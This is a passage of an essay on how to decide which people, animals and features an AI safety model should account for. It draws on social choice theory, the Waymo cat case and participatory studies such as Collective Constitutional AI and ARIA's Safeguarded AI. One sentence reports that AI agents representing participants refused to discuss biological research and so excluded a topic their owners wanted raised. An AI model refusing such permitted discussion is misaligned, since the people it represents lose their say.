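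Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can't avoid this choice by building an AI that follows the values of society as a whole, because society has no single set of values. Designers first have to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation).

Suppose a driverless car learns how fast to drive from its passengers. They gain from going faster and everyone else gets the pollution, but only the passengers have a say. Baum cites a study in which a driverless car's energy efficiency varied by 13 per cent depending on its programming. Even with a single passenger, the result can depend on how the car measures her values. If she is an environmentalist who drives fast, the car will speed if it copies her driving but save energy if it gives her a questionnaire. Either her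 driving or her answers could be taken as her real values.

Combining people's preferences can fail even when each person's preferences are clear. Suppose the gate's model has room for one more feature, and three people rank the candidates. A householder ranks cellars first, then gravel, then current speed. An angler ranks gravel first, then current speed, then cellars. A boat owner ranks current speed first, then cellars, then gravel. Cellars beat gravel, gravel beats current speed, and current speed beats cellars, each by two votes to one. Whichever feature the engineers add, two of the three people would have preferred the same alternative.

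The AI can't make these choices for its designers. It could ask people who ought to have standing, but someone would first have to decide whom it asks. Baum points out that women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Giving every being with standing an equal vote isn't an easy solution either, since bacteria would outvote humans, and so might AI systems if people made enough copies of them.

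### The all-affected principle

A popular answer in political philosophy is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *The All Affected Interests Principle*, Warren (2017) traces the appeal of this view to the basic intuition that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, Goodin (2007) argues for the view.

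1. A group can't vote on anything until it is clear who the voters are.
2. The group can't settle that by voting, because that vote would need voters too.
3. Some principle must therefore settle it. If any choice of voters were acceptable, Rhodesia, where a white minority ruled, would count as a democracy.
4. Most countries choose their voters by nationality, which usually reflects shared territory or history.
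5. The best reason for doing so is that people who live close together affect one another's interests.
6. That reason supports including everyone whose interests the decision affects, wherever they live.

The fifth step is the easiest to reject, because a nationalist may value a shared history for its own sake. Hardly anyone feels that way about the people who happen to live near a sluice gate, so the argument is probably stronger for machines than for countries.

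The main rival principle gives the say to people who are subject to a decision, meaning they must obey it. Goodin objects that a government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen but affects foreign ones too. The rival principle does have a clear boundary, and it explains why a baker gets no vote on whether another bakery may open across the street, even though the decision affects the baker's income. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, handles such cases by limiting what people may vote on rather than who may vote.

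For a safety abstraction, the all-affected principle is a better starting point than the all-subjected principle. The gate's software gives the anglers no orders, so the all-subjected principle would leave them out, even though the gate can wash away the trout eggs they care about. Some philosophers extend that principle to anyone whom a decision coerces, but washing away trout eggs doesn't coerce an angler either.

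The all-affected principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the group decides. If the town releases water in spring, it affects the anglers, and if it waits until summer, it affects the swimmers, so the town can't identify the voters until it has made the decision they were supposed to make. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome would leave better or worse off than the status quo. But somebody still has to decide which options are on the agenda, and almost any option could be. He concludes that the principle, taken seriously, means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything". *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading but objects that it defeats the principle's original purpose of drawing boundaries.

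### When the model decides who is affected

Engineers have a worse version of the problem because they use a model to identify who is affected. Suppose they start with a model that contains only the water level in town. In the model, the gate affects the townspeople, so the engineers consult them, and the townspeople ask only about the water level. The list of features is now consistent with the list of people, just as a specification can be consistent with a model that leaves out the cat, but the engineers can't tell from this whether anyone is missing.

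Including everyone who might be affected doesn't solve this, because the model also limits which effects seem possible. In a model that leaves out gravel, no gate setting can affect an angler, however reckless the setting is.

Engineers can avoid some of this by inviting more people than necessary at first, such as everyone who uses the river within fifty miles, and letting those with no concerns drop out. This carries little risk if the people invited only propose features for experts to investigate, but more if they also vote. Suppose a decision could cost 50 households £500 each and save 10,000 people downstream £1 each. With equal votes, the households would lose by 10,000 to 50. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss weighting votes by how much a decision affects each person. At one vote per pound, the households would win by 25,000 to 10,000. But somebody has to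 estimate those stakes, and if they use a model that omits gravel, they will put every angler's stake at zero.

Designers can also take complaints after release and let outsiders review what happened, and a death in San Francisco tested both methods. These methods can bring in people the model missed, but only if somebody notices the harm and whoever receives the report has a way to record it.

### The cat under the car

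KitKat was a tabby who had lived for six years at Randa's Market, a corner shop in San Francisco's Mission District. Late on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi stopped outside to pick up passengers, and KitKat went underneath it. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) describes how Meg Brigman, who had petted him in a bar twenty minutes earlier, crouched by the front of the car and tried to coax him out. When she moved back, the car pulled away and a rear wheel ran over him.

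Waymo said that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away", according to Mission Local (2025). It sent its sympathies and promised a donation to an animal rights organisation. In December the shop's owner, Mike Zeidan, released security footage, and Mission Local reported that KitKat had been under the car for about 25 seconds. Waymo said it had left Brigman out of its statement to avoid seeming to blame her.

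An interest can go unprotected because somebody denies that it counts, or because nothing in the model represents it even though everyone accepts that it counts. Waymo never said that a cat's life didn't matter, and the cat seems to have gone unprotected because the car's model didn't represent it. The car had no sensors underneath. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, said that a human driver would probably have seen the cat go under and remembered it. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, told The New York Times that the car probably couldn't tell that a woman crouching to look under it might signal a problem.

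People who were there proposed similar features. Zeidan wanted sensors under the car and pointed out that a child could have been there instead. Brigman, who supports Waymo, also wanted sensors, and a way for people outside the car to communicate with it. A bystander's only official option was to scan a QR code on the car, which opens a web page with contact details. The page may be adequate for making a complaint the next day, but it didn't help during those 25 seconds.

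Other people denied that this interest mattered. One reader commented under Mission Local's report that as long as the cars killed fewer people than human drivers did, it didn't matter how they handled cats and dogs.

Outside review was only partly effective. California's Department of Motor Vehicles told The Frisc, a local news site, that Waymo didn't have to file a crash report about KitKat, and the department took no action. Waymo had previously filed crash reports with the department about a raccoon and a vacuum cleaner. In early 2026 the department was rewriting its rules to require reports from every operator.

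Waymo reported the death to the federal road safety regulator. The written account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-12070* (2025) mentions both the cat and the woman reaching for him. But the form's standard fields list the other party in the crash as "Animal" and the injuries as "No Injured Reported", and they place the car within its operational design domain. A safety measure that adds up the injury field will therefore not count KitKat's death.

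KQED (2025) reported that Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, accused Waymo of treating "human beings and our animals as data points". Robotaxi companies need permits from two state agencies but no approval from the city. Fielder introduced a resolution asking the state to let counties vote on whether to allow the cars. ABC7 News' *San Francisco supervisor calls for new robotaxi rules* quotes Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San Jose State University, who warned that this would slow innovation and raise costs.

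The all-affected principle supports giving the neighbours a say, since they share the street with the cars. But a vote for or against robotaxis wouldn't show Waymo what its cars should detect. Margarita Lara, who lives around the corner from the shop, told KQED that she would "absolutely not" vote to allow them, while Zeidan said he would vote for more sensors. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) treats the question and the population asked as inputs to any democratic process. It describes six levels of public control, and democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run only at the highest level. At the lower levels, a company could hold a fair vote but leave animals out of the question.

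The neighbours also spoke up for KitKat because they loved him. Waymo reported another cat's death to NHTSA, noting that the cat had no tags "or other signs of ownership". That cat had the same interest in not being crushed. If designers add animals to a model only because owners complain, they will protect the owners' attachments, and strays will benefit only when the same sensors happen to detect them. Competition may push companies the same way. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (Price, 2026) reports that Musk used that insult in October 2026 while promoting a Tesla update designed to detect animals at night.

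Farm animals are much closer to a case of denial. Baum notes that robots already manage livestock in some places, and that if they learn their values only from people, they could continue the abuses of factory farming or make them worse. Such a robot might accurately track each cow's weight, temperature and position without counting the cow's suffering as a harm.

### The wheelchair that moves backwards

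Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, has described testing models meant to guide driverless cars through junctions. She tested them on a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, and every model would have driven into the friend. The developers said the models needed more data about people in wheelchairs. After retraining, the models would still have hit her friend, and with greater confidence. Treviranus suspected they had learned that wheelchairs usually move forwards.

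The anecdote is about early systems, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen. If a model's training data contains n wheelchairs and none moves backwards, a standard estimate of the chance that the next one will is 1/(n + 2), which is about 8 per cent after ten wheelchairs and 0.1 per cent after a thousand. More data of the same kind therefore raises the model's estimate of the chance that Treviranus's friend will move out of the way.

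Nobody denied that her life counted, and the developers accepted the complaint and acted on it. But they represented wheelchair users as a group and still missed the person the complaint was about. The all-affected principle could fail in the same way if the person invited to speak for wheelchair users, unlike her, moved forwards. Developers should let the person who exposed a failure check the repair. They could also have the car allow for anyone in a junction moving in any direction, which would protect people nobody had thought to invite but make the car drive more slowly.

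### People who don't exist yet

Suppose the sluice gate slowly releases a pollutant that will make the river unsafe in two hundred years. The people who will drink from it then can't complain now. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that leaving distant generations out doesn't breach the all-affected principle, because present people can't affect them. One argument for this comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who observed that large decisions change who meets whom, and so who is born. Without the gate, different people would live by the river, so the gate makes none of its actual future residents worse off than they would otherwise have been.

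Even if this rescues the principle, it makes the principle a poor guide to what the gate's model should contain. The engineers can know that future residents will need clean water without knowing who those residents will be, so it makes more sense to give standing to the future residents.

Giving future people standing doesn't settle how much their losses count. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people discounted future gains and losses at rates from minus 6 per cent a year to infinity, partly because the researchers measured the rates differently. Suppose a safeguard that costs £2,000 today would prevent a loss of £200,000 a hundred years from now. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, the loss is worth about £74,000 today, so the safeguard is worth buying unless the loss is very unlikely. At 5 per cent, the loss is worth about £1,500, and the safeguard isn't worth buying even if the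 loss is certain. An engineer who copies a rate from a survey of living people may therefore include future people's losses but give them almost no weight.

### Speaking for someone else

When people or animals can't speak for themselves, Baum suggests measurement by proxy, in which someone else describes the views they would have. A proxy can get a feature onto the list, as Zeidan tried to do for cats, and can speak with some confidence about needs that hardly vary, such as clean water or not being crushed. Choices between needs are much harder. For example, a proxy can only guess whether future residents would accept a dirtier river in return for a dam that protects them from floods.

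Proxies are more trustworthy when those they speak for can correct them. Treviranus's friend, for example, can say when Treviranus gets something wrong. A cow can't correct its proxy. A farmer can see which stall it avoids, but Baum warns that inferring a cow's values from its behaviour requires sweeping assumptions. Future people can't give any sign, so their proxy should be able to demand that the model track long-lasting pollution and delay a release until somebody has studied it, but not consent to the pollution on their behalf.

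Proxies also have interests of their own. If the water company appoints the trout's spokesperson, that person may be slow to find a problem with the gate. Anglers would be quicker to notice dead fish, but they want the trout alive mainly to catch them.

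## Participatory methods and what they have shown

People who can speak for themselves don't need a proxy, but they do need to be able to change something. A participatory method gives affected people or the public a part in a design decision, and these methods differ mainly in how much they leave open. Suppose the sluice gate's software scores each possible setting as

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a predicted outcome, such as the depth of water in the cellars, and each w is how much that outcome counts. Organisers can let people set the weights, change the list of outcomes, or redraw the causal model that predicts them. An angler who may only set weights can give the cellars a weight of zero, which amounts to dropping them. But no choice of weights will protect the trout eggs if none of the x's stands for them.

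### Weights on features that someone else has listed

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteer drivers to collect surplus food and take it to organisations that feed people. Its staff had to pick a recipient for each donation, often weighing need against the length of the drive. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff to design a program that would recommend a recipient for each donation.

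Participants compared pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in features such as distance, local poverty and the time since the last donation. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices, and participants could also write their own scoring rules. For each new donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and higher-ranked recipients get more points. Participants also decided how much weight each group's models should have, and on average they gave nearly half to those of the charity's staff.

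When the researchers ran the program on past donations, it assigned more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making the drives much longer. The comparisons also showed that the staff had been deciding inconsistently. The researchers built a tool that shows staff the program's recommendations and leaves them the final choice, but the published test of outcomes used only past donations.

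The features came from earlier interviews and the available data, so a volunteer who knew that only one of two pantries had a refrigerator couldn't have that taken into account unless it was in the data.

The Moral Machine involved far more people but gave them less control. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) ran a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should spare when it couldn't avoid killing someone. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The visitors were self-selected, and those who answered questions about their background were mostly young men who had been to college. The researchers varied nine features, including the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing legally.

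Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had considered some of the same features in 2017, before the results appeared.

| Feature | What Moral Machine visitors preferred | The German commission's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Species | People over animals, strongly | People come first |
| Number | Sparing more people, strongly | Software may aim to reduce injuries in general, but must not offset victims against one another |
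| Age | Young over old, strongly | Must not count |
| Gender | Women over men, slightly | Must not count |
| Physical fitness | Fit people over unfit people | Must not count |

In "The Moral Machine Experiment", visitors to a website chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Other things being equal, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. The paper presented its results as something policymakers should know about and might have to answer. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving held that in such an accident, a car must make no distinction by personal features such as age. A larger sample would not have settled this disagreement, because the commission wasn't trying to estimate what most people would choose. People can evidently disagree as fiercely about which features a machine must ignore as about which it must track.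 Germany put the ban on weighing personal characteristics into its road traffic law in 2021.

Visitors to the Moral Machine may also have agreed with the commission more than their answers suggest. Every question made them choose a victim, so they couldn't say that age shouldn't matter. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added the option of treating the two sides equally, and most people chose it. An average weight near zero for age wouldn't have shown that people wanted equal treatment, since it could also result from half the public favouring the young and half favouring the old.

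The German rule forbids using age to decide who gets hit, but it can't sensibly require a car's model to leave age out altogether. A small child is more likely to run into the road, so a car that recognises children can slow down sooner. An inspector would therefore learn little from a list of the features the model tracks and would have to look at how the software chooses between two bad options.

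Another weakness of weights drawn from people's choices is that people don't always choose the same way twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. On controversial cases, people changed their answers around 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and more often when they found the decision hard.

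If people's answers change because of random slips, asking the same question several times and taking the majority answer removes most of the errors. If someone gives an untypical answer with probability q = 0.15, the majority of three answers will be untypical with probability 3q²(1 − q) + q³, or about 6 per cent. But someone who wavers because the case is close to a tie has no firm answer, and a model fitted to their answers will still produce a precise weight. Surveys like the Moral Machine, which put each question once, can't distinguish random slips from near-ties.

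Answering everything several times also takes more time than most people have. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tried giving the work to AI representatives. An agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents, while another AI system writes the policy. In the main study, 746 people divided an AI safety budget among four priorities. For privacy, for example, these were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

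Each participant also tried two alternatives. In one, they joined the discussion themselves, with four AI agents playing other members of the public. In the other, they gave their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to speak for themselves. Using an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness.

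A separate experiment with simulated people measured who got their way. If someone wanted the shares p₁ to p₄ and the group settled on g₁ to g₄, in percentages, the similarity is

100 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|.

Someone who wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got 25 for each would score 80. Scores rose when a person told their agent to write at greater length or be less cooperative, and when the agent spoke later. Influence also depended on the AI model, with agents based on Claude gaining the most. The loudest people can dominate village meetings in a similar way, but here some participants might also be able to pay for a more influential agent.

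The format also limited what participants could raise. Anthis and colleagues first had simulated participants discuss open-ended policies on swarms of AI agents, but the participants were so easily satisfied that discussions ended at the first opportunity. The researchers switched to budgets because a fixed sum forces people to disagree, but the budget had no place for a participant's fifth priority. They also dropped 53 of the 6,000 simulated discussions because models refused to talk about biological research, so an agent can apparently exclude a subject that its owner wanted to discuss.

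### Choosing which features count

When hospitals don't have enough organs or machines, they must decide which facts about patients are relevant to who gets them. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Often several sets tie. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked about a hundred people recruited online which facts about a patient should break a tie and which should not.

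The public proposed features in their replies, but the researchers decided which three to keep: age, drinking habits and other health problems. They then asked 289 more people to choose between patients who differed in these features, and used the resulting weights in a simulated exchange, though no hospital used the result. In the simulation, the total number of transplants stayed the same, but patients with the less favoured profiles received fewer of them.

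Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) came closer to letting the public choose the features. In *Which Features of Patients Are Morally Relevant in Ventilator Triage?*, they asked 525 people in Britain to say in their own words what should and shouldn't decide who gets a ventilator when there are too few. Age was among the most frequent answers to both questions. A survey that asked people to weight age as one factor would have averaged these opposing views into a moderate weight and hidden the disagreement.

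A second group of 505 people judged thirty features from the first survey. They thought pregnancy and a long wait should count in a patient's favour, and a history of violent crime should count against them. British guidelines relied on likely medical benefit, and the public broadly agreed with that but also cared about how patients had behaved. The results don't settle whether the guidelines should have changed, but they show that an open question can bring in features doctors had kept out on purpose, so letting the public extend a list isn't always an improvement.

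Some disagreements about which features to list rest on beliefs about facts. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018) surveyed 576 people about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They asked whether it was fair to use inputs such as a defendant's criminal record, or the criminal records of friends and family. They also asked about eight properties of each input, including whether it is reliable, whether the defendant chose it and whether it causes crime.

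The researchers could use a person's answers about the eight properties to predict, with more than 85 per cent accuracy, whether that person would call an input fair. So two people who disagree about using family records may apply much the same standard and differ over whether a criminal family makes someone reoffend, which research could settle. The researchers could use the survey to find such disputes, but it gave the people surveyed no power over any court.

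In a companion paper, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues score a set of inputs by the share of people who accept every one of them. If 90 per cent of people accept each of ten inputs and their objections are independent, only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, accept all ten. If nobody objects to more than one input, the figure is zero. Organisers who put features to a vote one at a time can therefore end up with a list that few people accept in full.

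#### Rules for language models

AI companies have run the largest exercises of this type on the behaviour of language models. The features here are properties of an answer, such as whether it is impartial or accessible to disabled people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

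Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and statements they thought irrelevant or impossible to apply, kept those that different groups of voters supported, and rewrote them as a "constitution" for training a model. About half of it matched Anthropic's existing rules. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

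Anthropic trained one small model on each version. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's version showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. Neither model was a product, but Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models and credited this research, so at least one feature from the public reached a system that people used.

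The method was weaker on contested points. Voters split over whether AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so the constitution left the question out. Without a rule from the public, a trained model's behaviour when the two conflict will depend on the rest of its training. The organisers had also screened for participants who already knew something about AI.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes a trial, funded by OpenAI, that deliberately chose divisive subjects. It asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond to users in situations such as wanting advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed the participants about what they would pay attention to in that situation, which is unusually close to asking for a list of features. The institute treated the answers as values, asked participants which of two values was wiser, and compiled the results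 into a "moral graph". In the later paper, 89 per cent of participants called the final graph fair, including when others had preferred a different value.

The Collective Intelligence Project has also asked the public which dangers companies should test for. Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley* describes an exercise in which the project had a representative group of the public vote on a list of risks to evaluate. *Democracy and AI*, the project's own account, says that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes have used findings from its later public dialogues to shape what they evaluate. It doesn't name a test that a company added or dropped as a result.

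OpenAI has published more about what happened to its participants' views. Its Model Spec is a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Pilot studies with about 1,000 people informed some of the changes in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) then reported on a larger effort with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Without reading the Spec, each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, gave reasons, and wrote their own criteria for a good answer.

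OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time, and they disagreed mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. The figure probably overstates how well the Spec reflects people's views. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences likely influenced how the model interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than the Spec.

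Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went through internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. OpenAI rejected a popular request to allow political content tailored to particular people, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and deferred another to allow erotica for consenting adults.

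OpenAI overruled the participants and rejected tailored political content because of the scale at which it could be used, which was a good reason. Someone ranking four answers to one prompt sees a helpful letter to one voter, not ten million such letters. But OpenAI had chosen the format that hid this scale from participants. An organiser who thinks a feature might be decisive should show it to people before asking for their judgement.

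Two months after OpenAI deferred the request, Sam Altman announced that erotica was coming to ChatGPT, and in March 2026 the company backed away from the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) attributes this to technical trouble in testing and a turn towards business customers. As far as anyone knows, the participants' view hadn't changed, and it seems to have had little influence on either decision.

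Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned about exercises like OpenAI's. They distinguish three kinds of participation: work, in which people supply useful data; consultation; and justice, in which people have lasting power over the design. They call it participation-washing when a company collects the first two and advertises the third. OpenAI was open about how much power participants had. It said that changes would be harder to win the higher a rule stood in the Spec, and listed among the limitations that it never went back to participants to check the final proposals.

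OpenAI's later work has mainly improved the consultation. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned people's reasons into explicit scoring criteria for contested prompts. The criteria help predict how people will rank answers the researchers hadn't used. They also let a reader see which features led a crowd to prefer one answer to another, which a ranking alone doesn't show. OpenAI published the data. But according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a broad group of internal staff gives final approval to changes, though any employee may propose one and the company draws on public feedback.

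### Building the causal model together

People who know how a situation works may object to more than a list of features. Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) propose a way to use that knowledge in *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics*. In community-based system dynamics, affected people work with a trained facilitator to diagram the causes of a problem before anyone chooses the data. The diagram shows stocks (quantities that build up or run down), the flows that fill or drain them, and feedback loops, in which an effect influences its own cause.

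Such a diagram might catch the kind of failure that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated them as a measure of need. Suppose two equally ill patients each need $10,000 of treatment, but one has poor access to doctors and receives only $6,000 worth. The software predicts costs of $10,000 and $6,000. If the cut-off for extra care is $8,000, the second patient gets no extra care, access stays poor, and next year's costs will look low again.

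Black patients often had low medical spending because they couldn't get to a doctor. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise Black patients' share of places in the programme from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Adjusting a weight wouldn't have revealed the error, since the software predicted costs quite accurately. Someone had to point out that low spending can reflect poor access to care, and people with that experience would probably have drawn the arrow from access to spending in the first session.

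That is a reason to try the method, but weak evidence that it works, because everyone knows the answer in hindsight. Martin and colleagues made a proposal and did not report on an AI system that a community had helped to model. One test in which participants did change the model, and people acted on the result, took place in a flooded town in Yorkshire.

Pickering flooded four times between 1999 and 2007. The authorities had considered flood walls through the town, but the scheme had failed the government's cost-benefit test. *Doing Flood Risk Science Differently* (Lane, Odoni and colleagues, 2011) describes how a small group of residents and university scientists met about every two months for a year. The residents talked about what they had seen the water do, questioned the scientists' models, and pressed the idea of holding water back in the countryside upstream, rather than just commenting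 on a finished model.

One of the scientists wrote a new, simpler model to explore this, and the group worked through it together. They could place low earth barriers, called bunds, at different points along the streams and see how far each arrangement would lower the flood peak in town. The model suggested that many small barriers could make a useful difference. The group then showed its work to the rest of the town at a public exhibition.

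The idea became part of Slowing the Flow at Pickering, a scheme that the government began funding in 2009. Its partners built timber dams and small bunds, planted trees, and finished a large storage area in 2015. Heavy rain fell that Christmas, and Pickering escaped serious flooding. The partners estimated that the scheme had cut the peak flow by 15 to 20 per cent and kept water out of some buildings. This evidence is limited because it comes from one storm, and the estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without the scheme.

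Residents in the Pickering group changed which actions the model could represent, something no survey in this section attempted. Only then could anyone ask whether those actions were worthwhile. Like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, the residents knew things about the land that the experts' plan had missed, but they spoke up while the model was still being written.

Critics can fairly object that a handful of volunteers can't speak for a town, let alone for people upstream whose fields would hold the water. A deliberative mini-public is one answer. Organisers invite a large number of people at random, use a lottery to choose a panel that resembles the population from those who accept, and give its members time to hear evidence and argue. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), which proposes such panels for decisions about personal data, cites research showing that they deliberate well, can overcome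 polarisation and aren't easily swayed by the way elites frame an issue.

Random selection is better suited to choosing how much weight each feature gets than to finding missing features. If a share p of the population knows something important, a random panel of n people includes none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose one resident in a thousand knows where the trout spawn. A panel of 50 will miss all of them 95% of the time, and even a random survey of 1,000 people will miss them 37% of the time. An organiser who wants to find the eggs would do better to ask the angling club. But the club shouldn't decide alone how much weight the eggs get, and a balanced panel is much better suited to that decision.

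Even a well-chosen panel may have no power over whoever commissioned it. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, warn that companies can use participation to extract knowledge from communities and lend legitimacy to decisions already made. In a contrasting case they describe, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of recorded speech from its community in ten days to build speech recognition for the Māori language. It kept control of the recordings and refused to give them to outside companies. The Pickering residents had no control over the flood budget and depended on officials who liked the idea.

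### ARIA's attempt to put deliberation into safety specifications

These methods bear directly on guaranteed safe AI, whose safety specifications should ideally come from collective deliberation. ARIA, the British research funder, set out to develop ways to do this within its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Its October 2024 call, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months of research on how diverse groups could deliberate about specifications and acceptable levels of risk, and how to bargain over differences that discussion cannot resolve. The call cited WeBuildAI and Martin and colleagues as examples to build on, and Boerstler and colleagues among the work on limitations.

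One tool it mentioned is the societal risk curve, which regulators use for nuclear power and aviation. The curve plots the number of deaths, N, against F, how often the public will accept an accident that kills at least that many people. A town might accept a flood that kills ten or more people once in 1,000 years, and one that kills a hundred or more once in 10,000. A panel could usefully debate where the curve should run, but it would be setting weights on a feature that somebody else had chosen. The curve counts only deaths, so it leaves out trout eggs and homes that nobody can insure.

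ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page names the six teams that won funding. The AI & Democracy Foundation, under Aviv Ovadya, is working on deliberative specifications. Markus Brill at the University of Warwick is working on combining safety preferences. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute, which ran the moral graph trial, are working on better formal models of society. The other teams cover law-following AI, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify safety while protecting privacy.

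In November 2025, ARIA changed the programme around them. It cancelled a plan to give £18 million to a new non-profit that would train specialised AI for the job, and expanded the work on tools for mathematical modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the needed abilities.

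The current plan dates from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann confirms that the £18 million went to the tools and says that an international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. The plan keeps deliberation as a goal and sets the demanding standard that verified specifications should reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

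Ammann also argues that this matters more as the technology improves, because when AI can produce and check proofs by itself, most of what people still have to trust is in the specifications and assumptions.

There is little evidence yet on how well deliberation can supply such specifications. The funded work has produced formal rules for combining preferences, but these rules need preferences over options that someone has already described. The AI & Democracy Foundation says on its *Adoption* page that it designs and coordinates deliberative processes for writing formal specifications, but the page mentions no finished specification and does not describe what any panel changed. If the teams began in spring 2025 as planned, their 18 months ended around autumn 2026.

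The programme's division of labour may also limit what a panel can do. Under the 2024 call, domain experts develop the world models, while stakeholders deliberate about specifications and risk thresholds. A panel that wants the trout eggs protected will therefore need an expert to add them to the model first. The newer plan is less restrictive. It calls for tools that help people express goals and assumptions when their knowledge is tacit or partial, and for teams of people and AI to develop the models and specifications interactively. A convincing trial would include some of the affected people in those teams, as at Pickering, and publish the variables they added.

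## What to do when people disagree about what may be ignored

Even a well-chosen panel may disagree about what an AI's safety model should track. Designers of language models can sometimes avoid settling such a disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes models that present several views of a contested question, answer from a perspective they are given, or give each answer about as often as people in some population would. But a sluice gate has only one safety model and one position at a time, so the town needs a rule for turning many opinions into one list of features.

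Social choice theory is the study of such rules, and AI researchers have begun to borrow from it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of this work, describes alignment as partly a search for fair principles for including people's different values. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) expect a diverse group to be less likely to miss something important. They warn that combining people's answers naively can produce contradictions.

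Suppose the town council has to decide whether the gate's model should track the gravel where trout spawn. The anglers want it to, the water company doesn't, and the householders care mostly about their cellars.

### Tracking whatever anyone names

The council could track every feature that anyone names, including the anglers' gravel and the householders' cellars, so nobody would have to win an argument to get a feature included. Extra features are a small burden while they only take up space in a model, but a larger one once somebody has to respond to them.

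Suppose the town ends up with 100 monitors, each of which gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of days. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If a real danger arises on one day in a thousand, only about one alarm day in 630 will involve a real danger, and the operators will soon stop hurrying to respond. To bring the daily chance of a false alarm down to 5 per cent, engineers would have to cut each monitor's rate to about 0.05 per cent. The easy way is to make the monitors less sensitive, but then they would miss more real dangers.

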